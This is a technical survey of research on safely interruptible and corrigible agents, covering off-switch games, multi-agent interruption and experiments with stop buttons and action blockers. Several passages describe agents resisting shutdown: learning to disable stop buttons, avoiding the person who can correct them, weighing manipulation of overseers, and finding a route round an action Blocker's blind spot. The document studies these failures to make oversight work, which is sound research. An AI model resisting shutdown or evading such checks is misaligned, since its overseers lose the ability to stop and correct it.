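A designer can sometimes get the right behaviour in both cases by changing what the agent records. For the off switch, the agent could record the action that took place, so that Q-learning ignores the modification. For the whisky, it could record the action it chose, so that Q-learning treats the modification as part of the environment and allows for it. This works only if the modification depends on what the agent chose in that state and not on the rest of its policy, so it doesn't work for the supervisor who runs simulations.

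Neither way of recording actions solves the problem of interruptions announced in advance, which Orseau and Armstrong left open. A robot that treated its nightly shutdown as part of the environment would learn not to start a delicate job five minutes before it, but would also have a reason to prevent the shutdown. Its owners want it to prepare for the shutdown without trying to influence it.

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues found a similar conflict when they applied the 2016 idea to changes of reward. In their example, a robot is rewarded for collecting rocks, although its user wants diamonds. If the robot passes the user, the user corrects the reward. If the robot plans by its current reward and foresees the effect of a correction, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. If it ignores how a correction would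 change its later behaviour, it has no reason to avoid the user, so it receives the correction and collects diamonds.

The second robot also has no reason to protect its reward from accidental changes. Everitt and colleagues therefore base the choice between the two on whether it matters more to guard the reward against accidents or to let the user change it. Their result also assumes that the agent's reward function has no direct effect on the world. If other people could read the function and use it to decide whether to cooperate, the robot might have a reason to change it.

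*Corrigibility Transformation* addresses the problem for agents that know they exist and can be changed. It calls a goal interruptible if the goal gives the agent no reason to avoid corrections and makes the same actions best whether or not someone might interrupt them. This is a condition on the goal itself, so it doesn't depend on what an agent learns in the limit.

To construct such a goal, the designer gives the agent the option of refusing a shutdown request at no cost. The agent's reward for each action is then the long-term value that the action would have if the agent refused, plus a small bonus for accepting. Suppose a target is worth 10, the direct route has a 50% chance of a shutdown request, and a detour to disable the requests costs 1:

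| Action | Original value | New reward, with a bonus of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Go directly, refuse requests | 10 | 10 |
| Go directly, accept requests | 5 | 10.1 |
| Disable requests first, then accept | 9 | 9.1 |

The agent considers only this immediate reward, so it goes directly to the target and accepts any request. As in Q-learning, the value of an action leaves out the interruption. An agent that learned these values from experience would presumably face the 2016 problem again, since it would need to find out what happens when it refuses.

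None of this theory covers what happens to work that an interrupted agent has delegated to others. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) cites the 2016 paper in calling for standard ways to stop AI agents. It also recommends systems that track every subtask an agent has started or delegated, and procedures for resuming the work safely if the interruption proves unnecessary.

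## 2017: interrupting one of several learning agents

The 2016 results cover one agent and its operator. When several agents learn in the same environment, interrupting one also changes what the others experience. El Mhamdi and colleagues found that such a group can learn to avoid interruptions even if each agent uses an algorithm that is safely interruptible when the agent learns alone.

### The two cars

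In the paper's example, two self-driving cars travel on an endless road too narrow for overtaking. Adam sits in the front car and Bob in the one behind. Both cars keep learning from a reward for fast progress and a penalty for getting too close to the car ahead. If no one interrupts them, they learn to drive fast and keep a safe distance.

Bob never touches the controls, but Adam often takes over and brakes. Adam doesn't dare to brake when Bob's car is right behind him, so Bob's car makes faster progress by following closely, and it learns to do so despite the penalty. Adam's brakes still work, but he can't slow down for snow without risking a collision.

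Suppose that a minute at full speed earns Bob's car 1, a minute behind a braking car earns 0, and following closely costs 0.2. Adam brakes in half of the minutes when he has room behind him:

| Bob's car | Average reward if Adam never brakes | Average reward if Adam brakes when he has room |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its distance | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Follows closely | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The warehouse robot had similar incentives, but here nobody has interrupted the car that learns the bad habit. Orseau and Armstrong's method makes an interruption look like the agent's own choice of action, so it protects only the interrupted agent's learning. Adam's braking is part of the environment of Bob's car, so Q-learning correctly learns that keeping a distance in this environment is worth 0.5.

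The 2016 proofs for Q-learning don't apply here either, because they assume that an action in a given state always has the same probabilities of leading to each next state and reward. For Bob's car, these probabilities change whenever Adam's car learns or Adam changes how often he brakes.

Adam could also maliciously time his braking to teach Bob's car a dangerous habit. El Mhamdi and colleagues want to rule this out too, so their definition has to hold for every pattern of interruptions.

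### A definition without optimality

The 2016 definition compares an agent with the best policy it could follow if nobody interrupted it. In a group, one agent's best policy depends on what the others do. For example, if two agents earn a reward for choosing the same action, each agent's best action is whichever one the other chooses. Testing instead whether the agents reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy, wouldn't isolate the effect of interruptions, because many learning algorithms can fail to reach one even in simple games where nobody interrupts the agents.

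El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore test the individual steps of learning. They call a group of agents *dynamically safely interruptible* if it meets two conditions for every initiation function and every interruption policy:

1. Some sequence of θ, the probability that an agent obeys an interruption, approaches 1 and still lets the agents try every combination of actions in every state infinitely often.
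2. Once the agents' current Q-values, the state and the action are known, θ makes no difference to how an agent updates its Q-values.

For agent i in a group of m agents, the second condition is

$$P(Q^{(i)}_{t+1} = Q \mid Q^{(1)}_t, \ldots, Q^{(m)}_t, s_t, a_t, \theta) = P(Q^{(i)}_{t+1} = Q \mid Q^{(1)}_t, \ldots, Q^{(m)}_t, s_t, a_t)$$

A referee for the paper by El Mhamdi and colleagues asked whether either definition implies the other, and neither does. An agent that explores forever but never updates its table meets the new definition without learning anything. An agent that starts with the best policy and never explores meets the old definition but fails the first condition of the new one.

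The new definition covers every update from the first step, whereas the old one covers only the limit. But it still lets interruptions affect how often the agents update each entry, and El Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge that this can push a group towards one equilibrium when there are several. If an operator repeatedly makes two agents play action 1 in a game that rewards matching, their estimate for playing 1 together will rise sooner than their estimate for playing 0 together, and they may keep playing 1 after the operator leaves.

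### Neutral learning rules

El Mhamdi and colleagues define a *neutral learning rule* to find algorithms that meet the second condition. In such a rule, the update formula must not contain θ, and the data it uses must not depend on θ once the state, the Q-values and the *joint action* (the actions of all the agents at that step) are known.

Q-learning is neutral because it uses only the state, the action, the reward and the next state, and the effect of an action does not depend on who chose it. For example, a braking car has the same effect on the traffic whether Adam or the software applied the brakes. Sarsa is not neutral, because it also uses the next action, which an operator may have chosen. The repaired version of Sarsa from 2016 is neutral.

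A single agent with a neutral rule and enough exploration meets the new definition. For a group, the result depends on whether the agents can see each other's actions.

### Agents that see everyone's actions

A *joint-action learner* keeps a separate Q-value for every joint action. Bob's car would then have a table like this one, where −10 stands for a collision:

| Bob's car | Adam's car drives on | Adam's car brakes |
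|---|---|---|
| Keeps its distance | 1 | 0 |
| Follows closely | 0.8 | −10 |

When Adam brakes, he changes which entry Bob's car updates, but the entry is still accurate. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that joint-action learners with a neutral rule and enough exploration are dynamically safely interruptible.

However, Bob's car can't choose an action from this table without assuming something about what Adam's car will do. If it predicts this from past behaviour, it will expect Adam's car to brake half the time when there is room and never when there isn't. Keeping a distance is then worth 0.5 and following closely 0.8, so Bob's car goes back to following closely, even though every entry in its table is correct. El Mhamdi and colleagues recognise this gap and say that for such agents the second condition should cover everything the policy depends on, including predictions about other agents.

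They suggest *minimax* as a safer rule. A minimax agent picks the action with the least bad worst case, whatever the others have done before. Bob's car would keep its distance, because the worst case is then 0 rather than −10. Minimax is less useful when agents share a goal. In the game that rewards matching, both actions have a worst case of 0, so minimax gives an agent no reason to prefer one over the other.

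Joint-action learning also takes a lot of memory and trial and error. With ten agents and five actions each, an agent that tracks joint actions needs almost 9.8 million entries for every state, while one that tracks only its own actions needs five. The agents have to try each joint action many times, which for the two cars includes braking hard with the other car right behind.

EPFL's press release, *How can humans keep the upper hand on artificial intelligence?* (2017), proposes doing most of this learning in a simulation, such as one of the Swiss city of Sion and its shuttle buses. Developers would then install the trained program in a real vehicle and set its exploration rate low. This avoids real collisions during most of the training, but the accuracy of the learned values depends on how accurate the simulation is.

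### Agents that see only their own actions

An *independent learner* keeps Q-values only for its own actions and treats the other agents as part of its environment. Many practical systems work this way because it is faster. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that independent Q-learners are not dynamically safely interruptible. Q-learning is a neutral rule, but neutrality only guarantees that θ makes no difference once the joint action is given. An independent learner observes only its own action, and θ affects the actions of the other agents.

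The proof uses the matching game. Two agents each play 0 or 1, and both earn 1 if they play the same action and 0 if they don't. Only the immediate reward counts. At every step, an operator tries to make the first agent play 0 and the second play 1. Suppose the second agent's table already favours 1. When the first agent plays 0, it earns a reward only if the second agent ignores the operator (probability 1 − θ), explores (ε) and happens to pick 0 (1/2):

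$$P(\text{reward} \mid \text{first agent plays } 0) = \frac{\varepsilon}{2}(1 - \theta)$$

With ε = 0.1, this probability is 0.05 without interruptions and 0.005 at θ = 0.9. The first agent's estimate for action 0 is therefore one-tenth as likely to rise when the operator is interrupting, which violates the second condition.

The proof needs only this one update, and the change looks harmless, because the first agent should play 1 in either case. It does more damage if the operator continues. The first agent learns that its partner nearly always plays 1, and the second learns that its partner nearly always plays 0. If ε stays at 0.1 and θ at 0.9, their estimates settle around these values:

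| Agent | Value of playing 0 | Value of playing 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First (operator makes it play 0) | 0.095 | 0.905 |
| Second (operator makes it play 1) | 0.905 | 0.095 |

Each agent has learned to match the action the operator forces on the other. If the operator leaves, the first agent plays 1 and the second plays 0. At first they match in only 9.5% of steps, when exploration makes exactly one of them switch actions. Two agents that had settled on the same action would match in 90.5% of steps.

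### Discarding the interrupted steps

To fix this, El Mhamdi and colleagues assume that after every step each agent receives a signal if any agent in the group has been interrupted. All the agents then exclude that step from their learning. The signal reports only interruptions that an agent obeyed. If it reported every press of the button, an operator who pressed it all the time would leave the agents with no data.

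In the matching game at θ = 0.9, the second agent ignores the operator in 10% of steps, and it both ignores the operator and plays 0 in 0.5% of steps. When the other 90% of steps are discarded, it therefore plays 0 with probability 0.005 / 0.1 = 0.05, as it would without interruptions. Bob's car would likewise discard the minutes in which Adam braked, and its estimate for keeping a distance would return to 1.

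In *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*, deleting the interrupted trips made the poorer of two routes look like the better one, which seems to count against this repair. But the bias depends on how much the designer deletes. Suppose the poorer route leads equally often to a state worth 0, where the operator interrupts the agent, and to a state worth 2/3, so that its true value is 1/3. After 100 trips, the two ways of deleting data give these results:

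| Deleted data | Remaining evidence about the route | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| Every trip with an interruption | 50 trips, all to the better state | 2/3 |
| Only the interrupted steps | 100 trips, half of them to the worse state | 1/3 |

If the designer deletes only the interrupted steps, the step that took the agent into the worse state stays in the data, because the operator interrupted only the steps after it. The agent also ignores some interruptions, so it takes a few uninterrupted steps in the worse state and learns that this state is worth 0.

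Discarding is safe here because an interruption changes who chooses the action but not what the action leads to. For any given state and joint action, the discarded steps have the same mix of outcomes as the ones that remain. By contrast, El Mhamdi and colleagues explain that if the designer removes every step that ends in a certain state, the agent learns that it can never reach that state.

A real system could easily make this mistake. Suppose Adam takes over after his car skids, and the software marks the whole minute as interrupted. The skid then disappears from the data along with Adam's driving, and the cars learn that the road is less slippery than it is.

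The method wastes a lot of data even when the designer applies it correctly. If an operator tries to interrupt every agent at every step and θ is 0.9, two agents keep 1% of their steps and five agents keep 0.001%. One referee called the method "overly strong". In the matching game, an agent could safely keep the steps in which only it was interrupted, because they contain no misleading information about its partner. This would raise the share of steps kept from 1% to 10%, but the signal would have to identify the interrupted agent.

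Bob's car also loses every example of Adam braking. It has to learn how to react to sudden braking from other data, such as the times when Adam's car brakes by itself.

### An error in the exploration schedule

All of these guarantees require enough exploration, even with an operator who interrupts everyone all the time. El Mhamdi and colleagues give two pairs of schedules, both adapted from the 2016 paper. With m agents and n visits to the current state, the first pair is

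$$\varepsilon = \frac{c}{\sqrt[m]{n}}, \qquad \theta = 1 - \frac{c'}{\sqrt[m]{n}}$$

For a single agent, the schedule should match the 2016 one, which uses square roots, but setting m = 1 gives an exploration probability of c/n and an interruption probability of 1 − c′/n. The probability that the agent ignores the operator and explores is therefore cc′/n². These probabilities have a finite sum, since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to about 1.64, so the agent may stop trying some actions for good.

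Larger groups have the same problem. To be sure of trying every joint action, all m agents must sometimes ignore the operator and explore at the same step. The probability of this is

$$\left(\frac{c}{\sqrt[m]{n}}\right)^m \left(\frac{c'}{\sqrt[m]{n}}\right)^m = \frac{(cc')^m}{n^2}$$

The proof in the preprint has n where it should have n², and the published version has the same schedule. Replacing the m-th root with the 2m-th root fixes the problem. The probability then shrinks like 1/n, which has an infinite sum, and the schedule for one agent becomes the square-root schedule of 2016.

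The error does not affect the main theorems, which only require that a suitable schedule exists. The second pair, c/log t and 1 − c′/log t, is valid for any number of agents.

The corrected schedule makes large groups obedient very slowly. With c′ = 1, each agent still ignores this share of the signals after a million visits to a state:

| Number of agents | Signals that each agent ignores |
|---|---|
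| 1 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 3% |
| 5 | 25% |
| 10 | 50% |

If someone presses the stop button for all ten agents at once, the chance that they all stop is about one in a thousand. El Mhamdi and colleagues report no experiments on how much faster the schedules could be with a less persistent operator.

### Neural networks and agents that don't communicate

The proofs assume that each agent stores its Q-values in a table, but most practical systems estimate them with a neural network. El Mhamdi and colleagues warn that a network may fit too closely to the states that interruptions often lead to. They suggest changing the agent's *experience replay*, in which it stores past steps and learns from them repeatedly, so that it more often replays steps that came long after the last interruption.

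They also argue that their definition suits neural networks because it doesn't require proof that learning converges. But the definition covers only single updates, and a network's estimates also depend on how often it is trained on each state. Suppose a network can't distinguish a state worth 1 from a state worth 0. If it is trained on both equally often, it learns a value of about 0.5 for each. If interruptions take the agent to the worse state nine times out of ten, it learns about 0.1. Each update could satisfy the definition even though the interruptions changed what the network learned. The proposed replay method might correct this, but nobody had tested it when the paper appeared.

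The fix for independent learners also needs a signal that reaches every agent. A referee pointed out that cars of different brands may not exchange information. In the published version, El Mhamdi and colleagues conclude that safe interruptibility may be impossible for agents that don't communicate at all, and that cars would need common rules for reporting interruptions.

### Agents that never stop exploring

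In 2018 three of the four researchers worked with a master's student, Henrik Åslund, on agents with faulty or manipulated perception. Their paper, *Virtuously Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Åslund, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2018), also drops the assumption that an operator can interrupt an agent in every state. In its example, attackers send a self-driving car false traffic reports to lure it onto a small forest road. The attackers can predict where the car will go if it always takes the route that looks best, but not if it sometimes picks another.

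An agent can also mistake a dangerous state for a familiar one and repeat an action that is harmful there. If nobody can interrupt it in that state, it can escape only by exploring. With two actions and 10% exploration, it picks the other action after 20 steps on average. Åslund and colleagues therefore let the agent keep exploring a little forever, although it should still obey interruptions.

Such an agent never becomes fully optimal, so it fails the 2016 definition. It can still meet the 2017 definition, which Åslund and colleagues apply to a single agent. Permanent exploration can also make the agent obedient sooner. In his thesis *Virtuously Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Åslund (2018) proves that θ can rise as fast as 1 − c′/n if the agent never completely rules out any action. With c′ close to 1, the agent then ignores about one signal in 10,000 after 10,000 visits to a state, compared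 with one in 100 under the square-root schedule. But the designer then can't reduce the chance of driving off a cliff to exactly zero. Åslund leaves groups of agents and neural networks to later research.

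## 2016 and 2017: other proposals and the first experiments

In 2016 and 2017, researchers also tried approaches other than safe interruptibility. One group designed a robot that benefits from leaving its off switch alone, because a person pressing it is evidence that the robot was about to make a mistake. Another proposed connecting an interrupted robot to a simulation in which it keeps earning reward. A third had a person block an agent's worst actions and penalized the agent for attempting them. Researchers also ran the first tests on agents that learn with neural networks.

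### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) consider a robot whose only aim is to do what is best for a particular person. The robot is considering an action worth U to that person, who knows U, while the robot can only estimate it. The robot can act without asking, which is worth U; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

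A person who never errs allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting is worth the average of max(U, 0). A robot that doesn't ask has to make the same choice whatever U turns out to be, and gets max(E[U], 0) at best. Waiting is never worse:

$$E[\max(U, 0)] \ge \max(E[U],\, 0)$$

This holds because max(U, 0) is never less than U and never less than 0, so its average can't be less than the average of either.

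Suppose U is +10 or −8 with equal chance. Acting at once is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 8 = 1, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, because the person switches the robot off if U is −8. The robot gains from waiting as long as it considers both a positive and a negative U possible. Even with a 99% chance of +10, waiting is worth 9.9 and acting at once is worth 9.82.

Unlike an agent built for utility indifference, this robot has a positive reason to keep its switch working, and it needs no compensation. That reason depends on the person making an informed choice. If lightning switched the robot off half the time, waiting would be worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which is less than the value of acting at once.

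### When the person makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows fairly well what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

In the example with +10 and −8, let the person make the wrong choice with probability q. Waiting is then worth

$$0.5 \times (1-q) \times 10 + 0.5 \times q \times (-8) = 5 - 9q$$

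This is more than 1, the value of acting, only while q is below 4/9. The limit falls as the robot becomes surer that the action is good:

| Chance that U = +10 | Acting at once | Waiting for a perfect judge | Waiting pays if the error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 5 | 44% |
| 90% | 8.2 | 9 | 8% |
| 99% | 9.82 | 9.9 | 0.8% |

A robot that has learned a lot about its owner may therefore stop deferring to an owner who is wrong one time in a hundred. If the robot is completely certain that the action is good, any chance of a mistaken press is enough to make it stop deferring.

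A constant error rate may be too pessimistic, since people tend to make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In the model that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use, the person allows the action with probability

$$\pi(U) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-U/\beta}}$$

where a larger β means a less reliable person. With β = 4, the person wrongly stops the good action 8% of the time and wrongly allows the bad one 12% of the time, and waiting is worth about 4.1. If the robot's estimate of U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the robot's best alternative is

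$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, E[\pi'(U)] - |\mu| \Pr(C)$$

Here π′ is the slope of π, and C is the event that the person overrules what the robot would have done. The first term is the value of the person's judgement, which grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how strongly the person's choice depends on U. The second term is what the robot would lose if the person overruled it at random.

In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it less useful because it still had to pick an action to propose, and it picked badly when it ignored information it could have used. The harm was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

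Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop the bell curve and the particular formula for human error. They show that the robot's choice depends on only five numbers: the chance that the action is good, its average value when good and when bad, and the chance that the person judges correctly in each case. (The formula in their theorem has the wrong probability in its last term, but their proof has the right one.) If the person wrongly stops good actions at a rate of q₊ and wrongly allows bad ones at a rate of q₋, waiting in the example is worth

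$$5(1 - q_+) - 4q_-$$

The robot should therefore wait for the decision of someone who catches every bad action, even if that person stops almost 80% of the good ones by mistake. If the person never stops a good action, they only have to catch an occasional bad one for the robot to be better off waiting.

Wängberg and colleagues fit human error into game theory by treating a person who errs as someone trying to minimize their own utility. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) calls this counterintuitive and instead models the person as sending the robot messages about their preferences. The objection does not change the arithmetic in the original game, because the person has only two options and the wrong one is also the worst one. It would matter if the person had more than two options.

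### A robot with the wrong model

The robot in the off-switch game starts with a sound estimate of U. In practice, it would have to learn what the person values and might learn it wrongly. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a series of orders. The robot treats each order as evidence about the person's preferences, then takes the action that is best under its current estimate of them. If the person sometimes errs and the robot's model is right, the best robot of this kind does better than one that always obeys. It can do so only by sometimes disobeying, and in the long run it follows an order only when the order is the best choice.

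The robot describes each action by a list of features and estimates how much the person cares about each feature. Suppose three actions score (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1) on two features. No weighting of these features makes the middle action the single best one, so the robot won't follow an order to take it, even if the person has a good reason that the features leave out. In simulations with ten actions, robots that lacked relevant features obeyed too rarely and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with unnecessary features obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than the always-obedient robot. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving a robot too many features rather than too few.

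They also propose a check in which the robot obeys a fixed number of orders, for instance the first ten, and records how many of them its own estimate would have led it to obey if each had been the first order it received. With a suitable method of estimation and the right features, that should be nearly all of them. If it isn't, the robot's model is probably missing something, and the robot should go on obeying.

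Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* describes an error that this check would miss. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the broader theory behind the off-switch game, in which a robot pursues a person's goal without fully knowing what that goal is.) The robot's software wrongly treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. It therefore predicts the person's orders perfectly and passes the check. Once it starts choosing for itself, it performs the bad action every time.

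Carey's main example is a sign error. A risky action is worth 2 in half of all cases and −50 in the other half, and a safe action is always worth 1. The person knows which case it is. In one robot out of ten, a programming mistake turns the −50 into +54. That robot calculates that the risky action is always better, so it ignores any order to take the safe one. These faulty robots lose 50 in 5% of all games, which lowers the average payoff by 2.5. The other 95% of games can add at most 1.9 to the average, so nobody should use robots from this group.

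Adding an off switch doesn't help if a faulty robot decides whether to obey it, since the robot will decide using the same wrong figures. If the designers hard-code the shutdown, the person can order the safe action and then switch off any robot that disobeys. This policy is worth 1 with a working robot and 0 with a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But a faulty robot that can avoid the place where the switch works will do so. Carey therefore argues for a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, in a robot that has no incentive to remove it and some incentive to keep it.

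This objection is serious because people want an off switch mainly for when something in the robot has gone wrong. In the off-switch game, the robot is guaranteed to defer only if its beliefs about the person are roughly right.

### Later replies

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves point out another weakness. In their game, the robot can learn about U only from the person with the switch. If it could learn about U in some other way, it might disable the switch, find out U and then decide. In the example, waiting for a person with an error rate of 20% is worth 5 − 1.8 = 3.2, while finding out U exactly and acting on it is worth 5.

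Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, questions whether a robot would value the person's answer. The game's result resembles I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free information never makes a decision-maker worse off in expectation. Good assumed someone who maximizes expected utility and is certain of updating their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Designers may prefer a cautious robot that gives extra weight to bad outcomes, and such a robot sometimes does better by its own standard if it avoids information that could mislead it. Exact Bayesian updating is also too hard to compute in general. A robot that recognizes this can't be certain of updating correctly, and in some situations even a small doubt makes it rational to refuse free information.

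The robot may also mishear the person's answer. In an example that Neth takes from Stuart Russell, an assistant called Rob considers booking an expensive hotel for Alice. If its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, booking is worth 10 on average and asking first is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90, booking is worth 40 and asking 40.5. If Rob may mishear yes as no, or no as yes, asking is still better in the first case unless Rob mishears more than 31% of the time. In the second case, a rate above 1.2% makes Rob book without asking. Neth adds that nothing in current AI architectures obviously corresponds to maximizing expected utility, so it is uncertain how far this describes real systems.

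A robot may also know something that the person doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2025) finds that an AI may then avoid shutdown in optimal play, even if the person it assists is perfectly rational. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an AI is about to delete some old files. Deleting them is worth 5 if a backup exists or the person no longer needs them, each of which has a 50% chance, and −8 otherwise. Only the AI knows whether there is a backup, only the person knows whether the files are still needed, and the AI can't pass on what it knows. If the AI always asks first, a person who needs the files refuses, because deleting them is worth −1.5 on average. This policy is worth 2.5 on average. If the AI instead deletes the files without asking when there is a backup, and asks otherwise, the average is 3.75.

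Problems also arise when the agent doesn't know what the person has observed. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent uncertain of a person's wishes will shut down properly under certain conditions. These include that the agent knows what the person has observed, apart from a hidden variable it can infer, and that the person never asks for a shutdown when carrying on would be better.

*The Veto Variable* considers an agent that treats its goal as settled and expects no useful correction from people. To such an agent, people's power to intervene is only a risk to the goal. If the goal is human welfare, the agent has no reason to wipe people out, but it may still gain by manipulating the few who can stop it. For example, if a hundred people oversee an agent that serves eight billion, harming the hundred barely changes total welfare. The argument depends on how the goal adds up welfare, and it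 doesn't apply to an agent that expects oversight to correct its mistakes.

Each of these results depends on assumptions that a designer could try to avoid. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley (2024) offers his theorems about agents that prevent or cause a button press as a guide to which assumptions to drop. He proposes giving the agent incomplete preferences, so that for some pairs of outcomes it neither prefers one nor values them equally. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* instead gives the agent separate rewards in strict order of priority, with safety first, so that no amount of reward for the task can make up for a safety violation.

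### Moving an interrupted robot into a simulation

Riedl and Harrison's *Enter the Matrix* (2017) starts with a robot that happens to block access to its stop button during a trial. Nobody can stop it, so the trial lasts longer, the robot earns more reward, and it learns to block the button again. Hiding the button from the robot's sensors would not prevent this, because the robot might still discover that locking a door leads to longer trials.

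Their solution is to make sure the robot never loses reward. When someone presses the button, software inside the robot replaces its sensor data with data from a simulated copy of its surroundings and sends its commands to a simulated body. The learning algorithm continues the task in the simulation and keeps receiving reward while the operator steers the real machine out of danger. Unlike an agent under the 2016 scheme, this robot never has to ignore the button to learn.

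The simulation has to supply data in the same form as the robot's own sensors, which may mean photorealistic images or point clouds from depth cameras, so someone has to scan the real surroundings first. Actions must also have the same results in both worlds. The robot may learn to avoid the button if the task is harder in the simulation, or to get itself interrupted if the task is easier there.

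Returning to reality is also difficult, because the operator may have left the robot far from its work. The robot would then lose reward on the way back and could associate the loss with the button. Riedl and Harrison therefore run two copies of the agent after the operator lets go. One steers the real robot back without learning, while the other keeps working and learning in the simulation. When the real robot reaches a state with the highest reward the agent has ever received, the simulation ends and the robot adopts what the simulated copy has learned.

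They tested this with Q-learning on a small grid. The agent earned 10 for each step on a goal square and −1 for each step elsewhere. A simulated person walked around and sometimes pressed a button, after which the agent moved away from the goal under remote control. The agent could go to the button and disable it. Each version trained for 10,000 trials of 1,000 steps:

| Version | Reward per trial | Disables the button |
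|---|---|---|
| No interruptions | 9,967 | No |
| Interruptions only after training | 5,655 | No |
| Interruptions during training | 9,945 | Yes |
| Simulation, with the two-copy return | 9,967 | No |
| Simulation, with an immediate return | 9,758 | No |

The full method's score of 9,967 includes reward from the simulation, so it doesn't show the real machine's lost work. The machine spent 263 steps away from the goal or returning to it. Subtracting 11 points for each of those steps leaves about 7,070 for its actual work. The operator accepts that loss in exchange for a working button.

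The agent in the last row left the button alone only because it had not discovered that disabling it would have earned 9,945, or 187 more than it did earn. In a second layout, with the button moved and no penalty for being away from the goal, the version with an immediate return disabled the button every time, but the full method did not.

Riedl and Harrison offer no proof that the method always works, and their test world, a grid, is very easy to simulate. The agent must also have learned enough before its first interruption to find its way back. The method has no guarantee of working if the agent can inspect and change the software that switches its sensors.

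### The off-switch task in AI Safety Gridworlds

In 2017, a DeepMind team that included Orseau built a standard test of safe interruptibility for *AI Safety Gridworlds*. The agent has to cross a warehouse to reach a goal, for a reward of 50. It loses 1 with every step, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. The way to the goal leads through a narrow corridor with an interruption square. When the agent enters this square, there is a 50% chance that it has to stay there until the episode ends, still losing 1 per step. A button turns the interruptions off, but the agent has to make a detour to reach it.

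The agent learns from this reward, while the researchers judge it by a separate performance score that it never receives. This score equals the reward in episodes without an interruption. Suppose the direct route takes ten steps and the detour adds four. An agent that takes the direct route earns 40 if it is not interrupted and −100 if it is, for an average of −30. An agent that presses the button always earns 36. Pressing the button therefore earns much more reward on average, even though the direct route has the higher performance score, 40 to 36.

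The researchers admit that this score only approximates the 2016 definition. It can fail if the agent knows in advance whether an interruption is coming, because the score excludes what the agent does in interrupted episodes. They also warn that training an agent on the score could introduce a bias. For instance, the agent could raise its average by getting itself interrupted whenever an episode was going badly.

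The researchers tested two neural-network algorithms: A2C, which is on-policy and adjusts the agent's policy directly, and Rainbow, an off-policy descendant of Q-learning. They trained each for a million steps in 20 runs and discarded the worst quarter of the runs because A2C was unstable. A2C learned to press the button, while Rainbow ignored the interruptions, as the 2016 theory predicts for an off-policy algorithm. In the plotted scores, pressing the button made a difference of only 4 points.

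Rainbow passed only after a small change to its code. During an interruption, the environment replaced the agent's move to the left with a move upwards. The change made Rainbow record the upward move instead of the one it had chosen.

The agent Rainbow failed the whisky test, which Langlois and Everitt later adapted. It drank the whisky, which gave a reward of 5 but made 90% of its later moves random. It avoided the whisky when it used Sarsa's update rule instead of Q-learning's.

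### Learning from a person who blocks actions

The agents in these tests could make any number of mistakes. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) asked whether an agent could learn without making a single serious mistake. A person watches every step, and when the agent is about to do something catastrophic, the person substitutes a safe action and gives the agent a penalty instead of its reward. After a few hours, the researchers train a classifier, called the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions, and it permanently takes over from the person.

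This agent is meant to learn from interventions, whereas a safely interruptible agent is meant to ignore them. Which is better depends on why the person steps in. A driver who stops a car from hitting a pedestrian is correcting the car's choice, and the car should learn to choose differently. The operator who brings the warehouse robot in from the rain doesn't object to it fetching boxes, and penalizing every shutdown would only make the robot stay inside sooner. In practice, the two approaches differ in which action the agent records. Rainbow recorded the one the interruption imposed, while Saunders and colleagues attach the penalty to the one the agent proposed.

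They tested the method on three Atari games, with two of the researchers as overseers. The human phase lasted about four and a half hours, and training then continued under the Blocker for another 12 to 24 hours. They chose catastrophes that a person could prevent at the last moment:

| Game | Catastrophe | Result with blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Paddle goes near the bottom of the screen | None |
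| Space Invaders | Agent shoots its own barriers | None |
| Road Runner | Agent loses a life on level 1 | 1 death per 10,000 frames |

Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. In Road Runner, they died about once every 200 frames. Blocking therefore prevented about 98% of those deaths, but the aim had been to prevent all of them.

Agents that got a large penalty for a catastrophic action but were free to carry it out caused far fewer catastrophes, but never stopped completely. The experiments in Pong suggest that this was because the network forgot how bad the catastrophe was as it kept learning, and had to cause it again to relearn this. A trained agent still attempted a catastrophe about once in a hundred games. The attempts ended only when the researchers stopped the agent from learning and removed all randomness from its choices, so an agent that keeps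 learning needs a Blocker in place at all times.

In Pong, the Blocker even stopped an agent that had been rewarded in other training for causing catastrophes. In Road Runner, dying at the right moment lets the agent replay the easy first level for more points. An early version of the Blocker blocked the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another way. It went to the top right corner of the screen and waited there for the coyote to kill it. The Blocker had probably not learned to recognize danger in that position. The death rate rose almost to the level of an agent without oversight. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the training data and retrained the Blocker, which cut the average death rate by a factor of 20.

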